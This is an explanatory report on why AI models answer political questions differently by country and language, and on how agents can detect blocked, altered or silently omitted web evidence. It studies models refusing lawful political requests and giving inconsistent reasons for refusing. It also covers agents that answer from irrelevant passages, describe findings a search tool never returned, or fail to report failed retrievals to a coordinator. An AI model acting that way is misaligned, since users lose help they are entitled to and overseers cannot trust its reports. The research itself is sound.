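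Ablove and colleagues found explicit filter labels in the traffic of Qwen2.5-Max, which they could test only as a hosted service. Outsiders can therefore sometimes see the boundary between a closed model and its filters, although a service can remove such labels at any time. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that open weights make it easier to separate a model's own behavior from outside filters, but it is a little too pessimistic in claiming that outsiders can't see the boundary in closed systems.

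China's Interim Measures don't apply to organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. A phone company that sells an assistant running on the device still counts as a provider. The 2025 standard requires the device to check the model's output against a keyword library that updates whenever the phone is online, so a model on a user's own phone may have a filter even when the phone is offline. Three of the 133 services that completed their filings in September and October 2026 run on phones.

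Most users of the largest models rely on a company to host them, because the models are far too large for an ordinary computer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters (individual weights). If the agent in the dam example used Kimi, it might be able to report the exiles' figure of 140 through one host but receive only an error through another.

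## Why models answer differently by country and language

Suppose someone in Canada asks an AI assistant about the dam in English and is told that 140 people died. Someone living near the dam asks in the local language and is told that nine did. Censored search results could explain the difference, but so could causes unrelated to search.

| Possible cause | Effect in the dam example | How to test for it |
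|---|---|---|
| Available assistants | People near the dam can open only a domestic assistant | Send the same question to both assistants from one place |
| Company policy for a country | The company restricts answers for users there | Change only the user's apparent country |
| Prompt language | The local language leads the model to a different answer | Ask in both languages with the same documents |
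| Training data | The model learned mostly from articles that repeat the official account | Train copies of one model on different text |
| Learned refusals | The model declines to criticize that government | Turn off search and filters, and change only the country in the question |
| Retrieved evidence | The search returns only state outlets | Swap only the documents |

These causes can work together. Asking a question in another language makes the model draw more heavily on training data in that language, and usually changes the search results. A comparison that changes the assistant, the language and the search results at once can show that the answers differ, but not why.

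### Changing only the documents

To isolate the effect of retrieval, a researcher has to keep the model, question and language the same and change only the documents. The researcher must turn off live search so that the model can't find other pages, and put a fixed set of articles into the prompt instead.

For the dam, one set could contain four articles from state outlets with a death toll of nine, and another could contain four from the exiles' site with a toll of 140. A third could mix two of each. All the articles should be in one language and of similar length and date. Their order should vary between runs, in case the model gives more weight to the first ones. The researcher should also ask the question without any articles, to see how the model answers from its training alone. Because answers vary by chance, each condition needs many runs.

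Suppose 47 of 50 answers mention 140 deaths when the model reads the exiles' articles, but only 2 of 50 do when it reads the state articles. Changing the documents has lowered the share by 90 percentage points. The researcher can then keep the exiles' articles and ask in the local language. If 40 of 50 answers mention 140 deaths, changing the language has lowered the share by 14 points. If the model refuses to answer, missing evidence can't be the reason, because the articles were in the prompt.

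Removing the outlets' names in a further set of runs would show whether the model trusts some outlets more than others.

### Retrieving state media on territorial disputes

Li and colleagues, who built the WorldStateMedia collection, ran a similar experiment with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. In each question, they asked the model which of the claimant countries a territory belongs to, and a program retrieved the state media articles closest in meaning to the question.

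The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B. They retrieved either English articles, aimed mostly at foreigners, or articles in other languages, aimed mostly at domestic readers. They also varied whether the articles came only from the country associated with the question's language or from all the claimants. They compared the 16 resulting combinations of model, article language and source with answers given without retrieval.

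The study measured accuracy by how often a model's English answers agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of the 16 settings, raised it in 2 and made little difference in 6. When the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings. The models and the English questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the retrieved documents changed the answers.

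The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker evidence that the answers became less accurate, because a model that has just read Wikipedia will tend to agree with it. The questions also require the model to name one country, which may be too simple an answer. Russia controls Crimea, for example, but the territory is internationally recognized as Ukrainian. An answer that disagrees with Wikipedia may reflect a different interpretation of "belongs to." Questions whose answers researchers can check independently, such as the date of an election, would test accuracy better.

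Li and colleagues also compared each model's answers across languages. The answers differed most when the model read only English articles from the country associated with the question's language. This could be because those articles are more partisan or because models are more easily swayed by English text, but the experiment can't separate the two. When the models read articles from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, so an agent that gives the same answer in every language isn't necessarily more accurate.

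The articles came from both independent public broadcasters and state-controlled outlets, so the results don't isolate the effect of government control. All four models are now old, and Li and colleagues leave tests of newer ones to later work.

### From Chinese state media to a model's answers

Government-controlled news can also influence a model through the text it is trained on. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of this. The first five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

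The first study used 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that promotes Xi Jinping's political ideas. It searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles.

About 3.1 million of the Chinese pages matched, or 1.64 percent. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The researchers found a twelfth as many matches in a similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia.

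Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a company that left those sites out of its training data would still keep most of this text. This may also help explain why Li and colleagues attributed only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in their collection to state media, which they identified by web address.

AI companies don't publish their full training data, so the second study looked for signs that commercial models had been trained on the same text. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave each model the first ten words. GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models were therefore probably trained on the state text, but this alone doesn't show that it affected their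 answers.

The third study is the only one in which Waight and colleagues changed what a model learned. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news from the same period on the same topics
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that didn't match the state articles

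They then asked each copy 144 political questions about China and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the training had no real effect, each copy would give the more favorable answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model did so almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese.

The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but by less. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy, not an autocracy. The copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that China was an autocracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese.

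This is strong evidence that training on scripted news can cause a model to favor the government. The size of the effect in commercial models is much less certain. Llama 2 started with little ability in Chinese, and the state articles came near the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are mixed in with everything else.

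### What changes when the question is in Chinese

If state media shapes what a model learns in Chinese, the model should give more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to the same question, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt. The researchers had translated one answer in each pair, so the assistants didn't know which prompt each answer came from. On average, 75.3 percent of the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, so the Chinese answers weren't simply more positive about everything.

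The researchers repeated the comparison on more models, using AI models as judges. The Chinese prompt produced the more favorable answer in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. When prompted in Chinese, several of the models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, but not to the United States or Britain.

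The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real people, including 822 ChatGPT prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. In a separate sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30 percent were for information or opinions. A slant in ChatGPT's answers can therefore end up in documents that other people read.

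These two studies show that the language of a question affects the answer, because the researchers asked the same question in different languages. They don't show that state media causes the difference. People who write in Chinese may hold more favorable views of China for other reasons, and the third study found that even ordinary Chinese web pages made a model's answers more favorable. Government influence may extend to those pages too, since censorship removes criticism from them.

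### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues examined whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. In these languages, one country's media is likely to supply much of the training data. Spanish wouldn't qualify because its speakers live in many countries.

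The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and politics, in both English and the national language. They used an AI model to judge which answer was more favorable, then compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to answer questions about the country more favorably in its national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favorable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. Questions about the United States and China didn't produce the same trend, so it seemed specific to questions about the country itself.

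The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, public opinion and the amount of text online, and any of these could affect the answers. The Chinese studies make state media a more plausible explanation, but nobody tested this by changing the training data for Turkmen or Vietnamese.

The main tests used models from 2025 or earlier, although the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication. None of the six studies varied what a model retrieved, but an agent asked about the dam in the local language could favor the government because of both its training and its search results.

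### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

A question may not mean exactly the same thing after it is translated between Chinese and English, which makes it harder to compare a model's answers in the two languages. *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) proposed asking identical questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese instead. The words and grammar stay the same, but the characters differ, so a model may draw on more mainland text for Simplified and more text from Taiwan and Hong Kong for Traditional.

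Ahmed and Knockel checked whether the Common Crawl web archive contained censored material by looking for pages from 326 approved sites, which Citizen Lab had compiled from Chinese search engines. They found pages from 325 of them. In early tests, models' answers in Simplified Chinese tended to skip over subjects such as human rights abuses, while answers in Traditional Chinese covered them in more detail.

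In one example from *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) asked ChatGPT to describe the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The answer in Simplified Chinese covered their farming, music and festivals and ended by mentioning "tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer in Traditional Chinese described surveillance, mass detention and genocide.

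To compare answers on a larger scale, the researchers built a program that classifies text as closer to censored or uncensored writing, with 91 percent accuracy in tests. According to a summary by Lantern, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model showed a statistically significant difference on at least one measure, and answers in Simplified Chinese were more neutral and less opinionated. Asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced the difference but didn't remove it, so the language of the question and the language of the answer both seem to matter.

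The method is good at ruling out differences in meaning but less good at showing that censorship caused the difference, because the people who write in each script also differ. Writers in Taiwan might criticize Beijing more than mainland writers even if neither group faced censorship.

The amount of training data may matter too. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) tested whether models could give the correct regional word for a definition. Nearly all did better in Simplified Chinese, and when asked in Traditional Chinese they often gave the mainland word. The likely reason is that their training data contained too few Taiwanese terms. A lack of data can therefore cause differences between the scripts without censorship, but it doesn't easily explain why a model would mention detention camps in only one of them.

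Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status, in both Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided certain phrases associated with the Chinese government. GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but at most 13 scored differently in the two languages. Of the 15, Llama 3.3 70B passed nine questions in each language, and Qwen3 Max passed none in either.

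DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, which Ko interprets as a sign of deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. But the Chinese questions were in Traditional characters, so the model may have drawn on more Taiwanese text, and ten questions are too few to establish intent.

### Refusals about governments that punish criticism

A model can also treat countries differently when the language stays the same. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funded. One of the ten models was Meta's, but the Board reports that Meta had no part in the research.

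The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked the models in English to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions, give opinions on them, and justify or joke about violence against them. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

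The models refused to write critical flyers and limericks in 14 percent of cases for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. Overall refusal rates hardly differed for the other requests, at 41 percent in both groups for opinions, and 94 and 92 percent for violent material.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
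| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The figures for individual models are less reliable than the averages because the report isn't entirely consistent. Its text says Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write critical material, but a table shows it refusing a quarter of such requests about Taiwan.

The models' explanations weren't reliable either. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes responded that it wouldn't make protest materials about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers criticizing Donald Trump and all five criticizing King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarchy when refusing requests about Thailand.

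### What the Australian test leaves open

The Board changed the country in its questions but sent every request from an internet address in Australia, so its results can't show whether a person in Bangkok gets different answers from a person in Brisbane. The Board acknowledges that it didn't study location. To do so, it would have to send identical requests from both cities through the companies' own apps, because an app may apply national rules that don't exist in the cloud services the Board used. The Board also turned off those services' optional content filters.

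The study shows that a country's restrictions can affect people outside it. A model could give an Australian less help planning a lawful protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government than one against the British government.

The Board's results don't show that speech laws cause the refusals. A model's training data may include thousands of English jokes about American presidents and very few about Cambodian institutions. The Board counted a limerick with no criticism as a refusal, so it could have counted a model as refusing when the model had too little information about the subject to mock it.

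Models may also answer differently because of the risk to the user. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country, so a model might reasonably infer that the user was there and could be arrested. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive places.

Speech laws also don't easily explain Taiwan's refusal rate, which was the fifth highest of the ten even though Taiwan has strong protections for free speech. The models may have been avoiding a well-known international dispute. Turkey is a partial exception in the other direction because it restricts speech, yet Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers criticizing President Erdoğan.

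### Changing only the country's name

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched their requests more closely. They wrote prompts about lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organizing a petition, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
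|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

These are the shares of English prompts the models refused. The invented places show that the models weren't just reacting to an unfamiliar name. When asked to help with a petition, Kimi gave detailed advice for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

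The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organize people and 32.6 percent of requests to express an opinion. They also refused to help with many pro-government campaigns. Researchers have found a similar pattern in censorship on Chinese social media, where posts that could mobilize people are more likely to be removed than posts that only criticize.

The American models also treated China differently, so Chinese law can't be the only reason. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's filters as refusals, so the 86.1 percent reflects those filters as well as what the models learned. Two small open-weight models had a narrower gap, refusing 36.8 percent of requests about China and 22.2 percent of those about other places. This suggests that training accounts for some of the difference.

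Counting only explicit refusals can also make models seem more helpful in Chinese than they are. When the researchers asked in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and foreign countries shrank by about 42 percentage points. But the models avoided the task without openly refusing in 23 percent of their answers to political requests, compared with 2 percent in English.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for omissions as well as refusals. They had 14 models describe 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. An answer counted as an omission if it left out an accusation or achievement that most other answers included. They concluded that models mainly censor information about figures from their makers' own countries. Because the method relies on differences between answers, it can't detect when nearly all the models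 leave out the same fact.

### Which assistants people can use

For many users in China, the biggest difference may be which assistants they can use. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Ahmed and colleagues report that most Western chatbots, including Gemini, are also unavailable there.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused no more than 3 percent of the time. Chinese models also gave some completely wrong answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

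Chinese and American models both refused sensitive questions more often in Chinese than in English, but refusal rates differed much more between the two groups of models than between the two languages. The groups were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions about China.

Pan and Xu consider Chinese regulation the most likely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the government's rules for AI services took effect in August 2023. This fits their explanation, but ChatGLM is only one model and may have differed from the others in many ways. They acknowledge that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

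### How companies respond to national law

China's requirements are public, but much less is known about how companies elsewhere respond when a government wants an assistant to avoid a subject. According to the Oversight Board, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell their users not to break local laws. These terms apply to users' conduct and don't cover whether a company will change its assistant's answers at a government's request.

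Google's AI principles and the original version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude refer to human rights. These references could give the companies a reason to resist some government demands, but a general principle doesn't settle what to do in a particular case. The Board considers it unclear how AI companies handle conflicts between national laws and international human rights standards. It wants them to publish their policies and disclose government requests that affect what their models write.

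Social media companies can hide a post in a country where the law forbids it and leave it visible everywhere else. An AI company could similarly filter answers only for users in that country. A refusal that the model learned in training is harder to confine because it applies wherever the model is used, so someone in Australia may encounter a restriction that no Australian law requires.

A company that rejects a government's demands may lose access to the country, and its users there may have to switch to a domestic assistant that refuses to answer far more questions. Complying could keep those users better informed, provided the restriction is narrow and they know about it. But if the company agrees to repeat official claims as fact, such as a death toll, its users may be no better off than with the domestic assistant.

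## Detecting blocked, altered or missing evidence

An agent will look elsewhere for the exiles' report only if it notices that the report is missing. It can investigate a page that fails to load, but search results give no sign that an article has been left out, so detecting omissions requires different tests.

### Steps for a page that fails or looks wrong

An agent could take five steps when it can't open a page or suspects that a page isn't genuine. The fetching tool has to carry out most of these steps, because the model receives only what the tool passes on.

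| Step | What the result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log the stage at which the request failed | Filters that act only at a later stage | Whether the failure was deliberate |
| Validate the certificate | A substituted page, if the certificate is valid | Changes by the site or its delivery network |
| Send a control request from elsewhere | A dead site, if the control gets the page | Whether a filter or the site itself refused the user |
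| Compare the page with known block pages | An ordinary fault, if the page matches one | Every cause, if it matches none |
| Look for dated archive copies | A wrong address, if a copy exists | Whether the page is still online |

The log should include the resolver, the addresses it returned, the certificate, the status code, the time and the vantage point. An SNI filter can't cause a failed name lookup, because it acts after the lookup. But a failed connection or certificate check can still result from DNS tampering, because a forged DNS answer may cause no error until then.

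A "forbidden" code that arrives over HTTPS with a valid certificate almost certainly came from the website or its delivery network, because an internet provider can't insert a response into that connection. Without such details, a failure is hard to interpret. In *WebFovea* (2026), a study of web agents on live sites, 16 of 100 tasks depended on sites that the researchers couldn't reach from their network. A national filter, a refusal by the site or a broken server could each explain a failure like that.

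Developers should leave a fetching tool's certificate check on, even though turning it off avoids errors. The tool should also save the names in a bad certificate before discarding the page, because those names sometimes identify who blocked it.

The agent's operator (the person or company that runs it) should authorize a second network connection for the control request in advance. An agent that finds its own VPN or proxy could break a law or an employer's rules on the user's behalf, and would show a stranger what the user is reading. The control request should be for the same page, made within a few minutes of the original, with the same language settings and the same kind of software, so that only the network differs.

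If the control gets the page, the site is working and something blocked the user's request. A second network in the user's country can show whether a single provider is responsible, but it can't distinguish geoblocking from a national filter, because both would affect that network too. In the Cuba study described earlier, researchers had to trace the route of each failed connection to tell the two apart.

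The tool can also compare the two copies to look for alterations. It should fetch the control copy twice and ignore anything that differs between those two fetches. It should then compare particular facts, such as the death toll, instead of the page's length.

Public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of web pages. If an archive has the exiles' article from Tuesday, the address is correct and the article existed on Tuesday. A copy made after the user's first failure also shows that the archive's crawler could open the page while the user couldn't. Two dated copies can reveal an edit, such as a toll lowered from 140 to 90 overnight, but not who asked for it. A missing copy means little, because archives miss many pages and some sites block their crawlers.

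### Using certificates to find forged DNS answers

*CERTainty* (Tsai, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the certificate check to find forged DNS answers in bulk. The older method compared a resolver's answers with those of control resolvers and, if the addresses differed, checked details such as which company's network each address belonged to. With that method, content delivery networks often made genuine answers look suspicious.

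CERTainty tests whether the server at an address returned by DNS has a valid certificate for the requested site. The researchers started with 2.93 billion DNS results that Censored Planet had collected between May and November 2022. They connected to the returned addresses from North America, named the site in the SNI field, and checked whether the certificate carried the site's name and came from an authority that Firefox trusts.

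The researchers connected from a university network with no filter of its own, so a bad certificate probably came from the server at that address rather than from interference along the way. An agent could do the same by passing the address from the user's resolver to its control server, which would then connect to that address. If the control server gets a valid certificate, the DNS answer was genuine and the problem is somewhere else.

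| Certificate | Responses | Share with a known block page | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name, untrusted authority | 2,923 | 86% | A filtering product posing as the site |
| Wrong name, trusted authority | 24,029 | 10% | A forged Chinese answer that points to another company's server |
| Wrong name, untrusted authority | 4,514 | 92% | A server that a provider or filtering company uses for blocking |

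No page with a valid certificate matched a known block page. Most responses in the middle row came from Chinese resolvers, which sent users to addresses belonging mainly to Facebook and Twitter. In the dam example, the agent would request the exiles' site and receive Facebook's certificate.

The older method did much worse. In the scan the researchers analyzed, it flagged about 684,000 answers as forged, but 72 percent of those led to a server with a valid certificate. It also accepted 9.7 percent of the answers that CERTainty identified as forged, nearly all because the false address belonged to the same delivery network as the real site. Some filtering companies host their block pages on such networks.

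Matching block pages would also have missed 82 percent of the cases CERTainty detected, which had an invalid certificate but no recognizable block page. Some of those certificates still contained clues to the source of the blocking. One carried the name "illegal.mdes.go.th", which belongs to Thailand's Ministry of Digital Economy and Society, although the page had no meaningful content.

An invalid certificate suggests tampering only if the control request gets a valid one, because some sites' certificates are invalid even without tampering. Of 5,898 certificates from the control requests, 72 were invalid, including those of some American military sites, whose certificates come from a government authority that browsers don't trust.

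The method also doesn't work for an address where no web server responds. Tsai and colleagues found 83 Russian resolvers that each sent between 20 and 114 domains, including the BBC's, to a single address where both of the usual web ports were closed. A Russian block page was available there only on port 444, which no browser would try, so an agent would have received only a connection error.

### Why certificate authorities check from several networks

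A valid certificate is good evidence only if the certificate authority issued it to the site's real owner. To get one, an applicant typically places a random value on the site or in its DNS records, and the authority looks it up over the internet. An attacker who can divert that lookup can supply the value and get a certificate for someone else's site.

Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and a network that falsely announces another's addresses can attract traffic meant for them. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), attackers have used such hijacks to get certificates and impersonate HTTPS websites. Hijacks are hardest to prevent when the false announcement covers exactly the same range of addresses as the genuine one. Such an announcement misleads only part of the internet, so a check from a distant network may still reach the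 real site.

The certificate authority Let's Encrypt began checking each domain from several networks in February 2020. An attacker then had to divert the requests sent by its main data center and by at least two of three remote ones (Let's Encrypt, 2020). In 2024 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to require such checks. All 22 authorities that voted were in favor, and no browser maker voted against.

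*Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, the section of the rules that covers these checks, has required at least four remote networks since June 15, 2026, and will require at least five from December 15. These networks must be at least 500 kilometers apart. An authority that uses two to five remote networks may issue the certificate even if one fails to confirm the result. The networks that confirm it must be in at least two of the world regions that internet registries use.

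Two further conditions keep the checks independent. The remote networks must not share stored results, such as a DNS cache, because one forged answer could then corrupt all their results. An authority may retry a failed check immediately, but it must not count confirmations from the earlier attempt.

*Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* reports that validating domains from multiple vantage points added negligible delay over more than 300 million certificates. Legitimate requests failed about as often as with a single vantage point.

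An agent's control requests should follow the same principles. A control server that uses the user's resolver would receive the same forged answer, so each vantage point needs its own resolver, preferably on a distant network. However, the agent needs only one vantage point that can get the genuine page, rather than the near-unanimity an authority needs before it issues a certificate.

The rule also protects the exiles' site better if they host it abroad, because a hijack confined to the country with the dam shouldn't affect distant networks. If they host it inside the country, every check has to end on a network that the government may control.

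### The chance that an alarm is real

Even a good test for blocking produces mostly false alarms when few pages are blocked. For example, if 2 percent of the pages an agent tries are blocked, and a test catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, about 72 percent of its alarms will be false.

Out of 10,000 pages, 200 are blocked, and the test catches 190 of them. It also raises 490 false alarms among the 9,800 pages that aren't blocked. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

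190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percent. A second, independent test of those 680 pages would raise an alarm for about 180 of the blocked ones and 25 of the others. The chance of blocking after two alarms is about 88 percent.

The same calculation also works with odds. The odds of blocking start at 2 to 98, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 19 (0.95 / 0.05). If the second test raises no alarm, it divides the odds by 19, and the chance of blocking goes back to 2 percent.

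The result depends heavily on the starting figure. For a site run by exiles in a country with strict press controls, an agent might reasonably start at 50 percent, and a single alarm would raise the chance to 95 percent. For a gardening site in Canada, even a starting figure of 2 percent is much too high.

These figures greatly overstate the value of repeating the test from the same network. The second attempt uses the same resolver, much the same route and the same IP address, so whatever caused the first false alarm may well cause another. For example, the site may reject requests from that address, or the resolver may have stored a wrong answer.

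Suppose four in five false alarms have a lasting cause of this kind. Repeating the test would then produce 392 of the 490 false alarms again, plus about five others by chance. It would also reproduce about 180 of the real alarms. After two alarms, the chance of blocking would be 31 percent, barely higher than after one.

Repeating a request still helps rule out brief faults. Liang and colleagues, who measured how blocking varies by route, retried each timed-out request four times before counting it as blocked. They also point out that requests from different parts of a country often converge on the same few networks. Two users in different cities may therefore encounter the same filter or the same faulty equipment. A vantage point in another country, with its own resolver, is more likely to give an independent result.

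### Looking for what a search left out

To find an article that a search engine has omitted, the agent has to search in more than one way and compare the results.

One method is the paired query, in which the agent sends the same question twice and changes one thing. For the dam, it could search for the death toll in English and in the local language, on two engines with separate indexes. It should send each version at least twice, as Chen and Koudas did for their localization index. A difference between versions needs explaining only if it is larger than the difference between repeats of the same version.

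A single search can miss much of what an engine can find. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT questions unrelated to location, the answers for any one city named only 19 percent of the businesses it recommended across all 15 American cities.

Paired queries in different languages also need a comparison with an uncontroversial topic. Google's overviews in Chinese and English had very few sources in common even for everyday questions, so a small overlap for the dam is no sign of censorship. The agent could also search in both languages for a football match in the same country. If the sources differ as much for the match as for the dam, language alone may explain the difference.

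Searching for a page that the agent already knows exists, perhaps from an archive or another search engine, is more informative. Suppose one engine finds the exiles' article on the dam and another doesn't. The agent can search the second engine for the article's exact headline, then for the headline of a football report that the exiles published the same day. If only the football report appears, the engine has crawled the site, which makes it more likely that it removed the dam article. If neither appears, the engine may never have crawled the site, or it may have removed the whole site from its results.

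The comparison becomes more reliable with more searches. If the headline search finds the article in three out of three attempts on one engine and none out of three on the other, the difference could easily be luck. Were the engines equally likely to return the article, all three successes would fall on the first engine 1 time in 20. With nine successes in ten attempts against none in ten, the figure is about 1 in 17,000. The agent should spread the attempts out, because an engine may return the same stored results several times in a row. Even a very small probability shows only that the engines differ, not that anyone censored the article.

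The agent's own mistakes can also look like omissions. *Needle in the Web* (2025), which tests whether agents can find particular pages, reports that open-source agents confused a search of one site with a search of the whole web, and sometimes failed to return the right page even when it was in the results. A search for a known page should therefore use a fixed query, and a program should check the list of results directly.

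### Whether agents notice bad retrieval

Recent tests suggest that many agents don't react well to missing evidence unless something makes the problem obvious, and sometimes not even then.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on factual questions about subjects such as books and economic growth. In one setup, a single agent did all the searching. In another, a coordinating agent passed each part of the task to a helper and saw only the helper's final answer.

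The single agents received a 403 code on 13 percent of their attempts to open a page, and a page with no usable text on another 3 percent. Refusals are evidently common in ordinary research, so an agent that treated every 403 as censorship would raise many false alarms.

When a page visit returned a 403 error, the single agents still answered 73 percent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 percent when the coordinator had to delegate. A single agent receives the error and can try another source, while a coordinator may never be told about it. In one case, a helper couldn't open the World Bank's website because of the site's policy on bots. It didn't report this, and the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

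This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two setups may have encountered errors on different items, some harder than others. But the 19-point gap is much larger than the overall difference between the setups, which was 9 points for recent facts and close to zero for older ones. Telling helpers to report failed retrievals brought only limited gains, so a fetching tool should probably pass its error log directly to the coordinator.

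*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) is the closest test of silent omission. The researchers used 557 questions and a search index of Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the articles that contained the answer, and the search tool returned the next-best passages without indicating that anything was missing. The correct response was "unknown".

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) did so 24 percent of the time on average and gave a wrong answer 65 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 admitted they didn't know in 1.4 percent of cases. Across all the agents, about two-thirds of the wrong answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage.

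The researchers then had the tool return a short message instead, stating that it had found no reliable results. Haiku and the Qwen models answered "unknown" 84 percent of the time, and their wrong answers fell to about 10 percent. Sonnet and Opus hardly changed. They answered from memory and were right 39 percent of the time. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, almost never answered "unknown", and in 72 percent of its wrong answers its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned.

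The model's memory would not help with the dam, because the dam collapsed after the model was trained. In Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, models without search correctly answered only 1 percent of questions about such recent facts.

A warning from the tool placed above the usual results had almost no effect. Among the models that responded to the tool's messages at all, a suggestion to answer "unknown" worked best. For Sonnet and Opus, an instruction at the start of the task worked better than any message from the tool, but it raised their rate of "unknown" answers to only 17 percent.

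In these experiments, the researchers had removed the answers themselves, so the tool had accurate information about which ones were missing. A real search tool has to estimate whether an answer is missing. In tests with the smaller Qwen model, the best detector used a language model to assess the passages. It detected 61 to 71 percent of the missing answers but also rejected the results for about a third of the questions the index could answer.

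Other studies confirm that incomplete results are common. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) found that the most frequent problem in a collection of scientific tools for agents was missing data, not complete failure. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributed 22.8 percent of search agents' failures to evidence they never retrieved. Across all types of failure, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive mistake without correcting it.

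*SearchAuditor* found that the agents that searched most had fewer failures from missing evidence (16 to 19 percent, compared with 29 to 33 percent for those that searched least). But they made more mistakes with the evidence they found.

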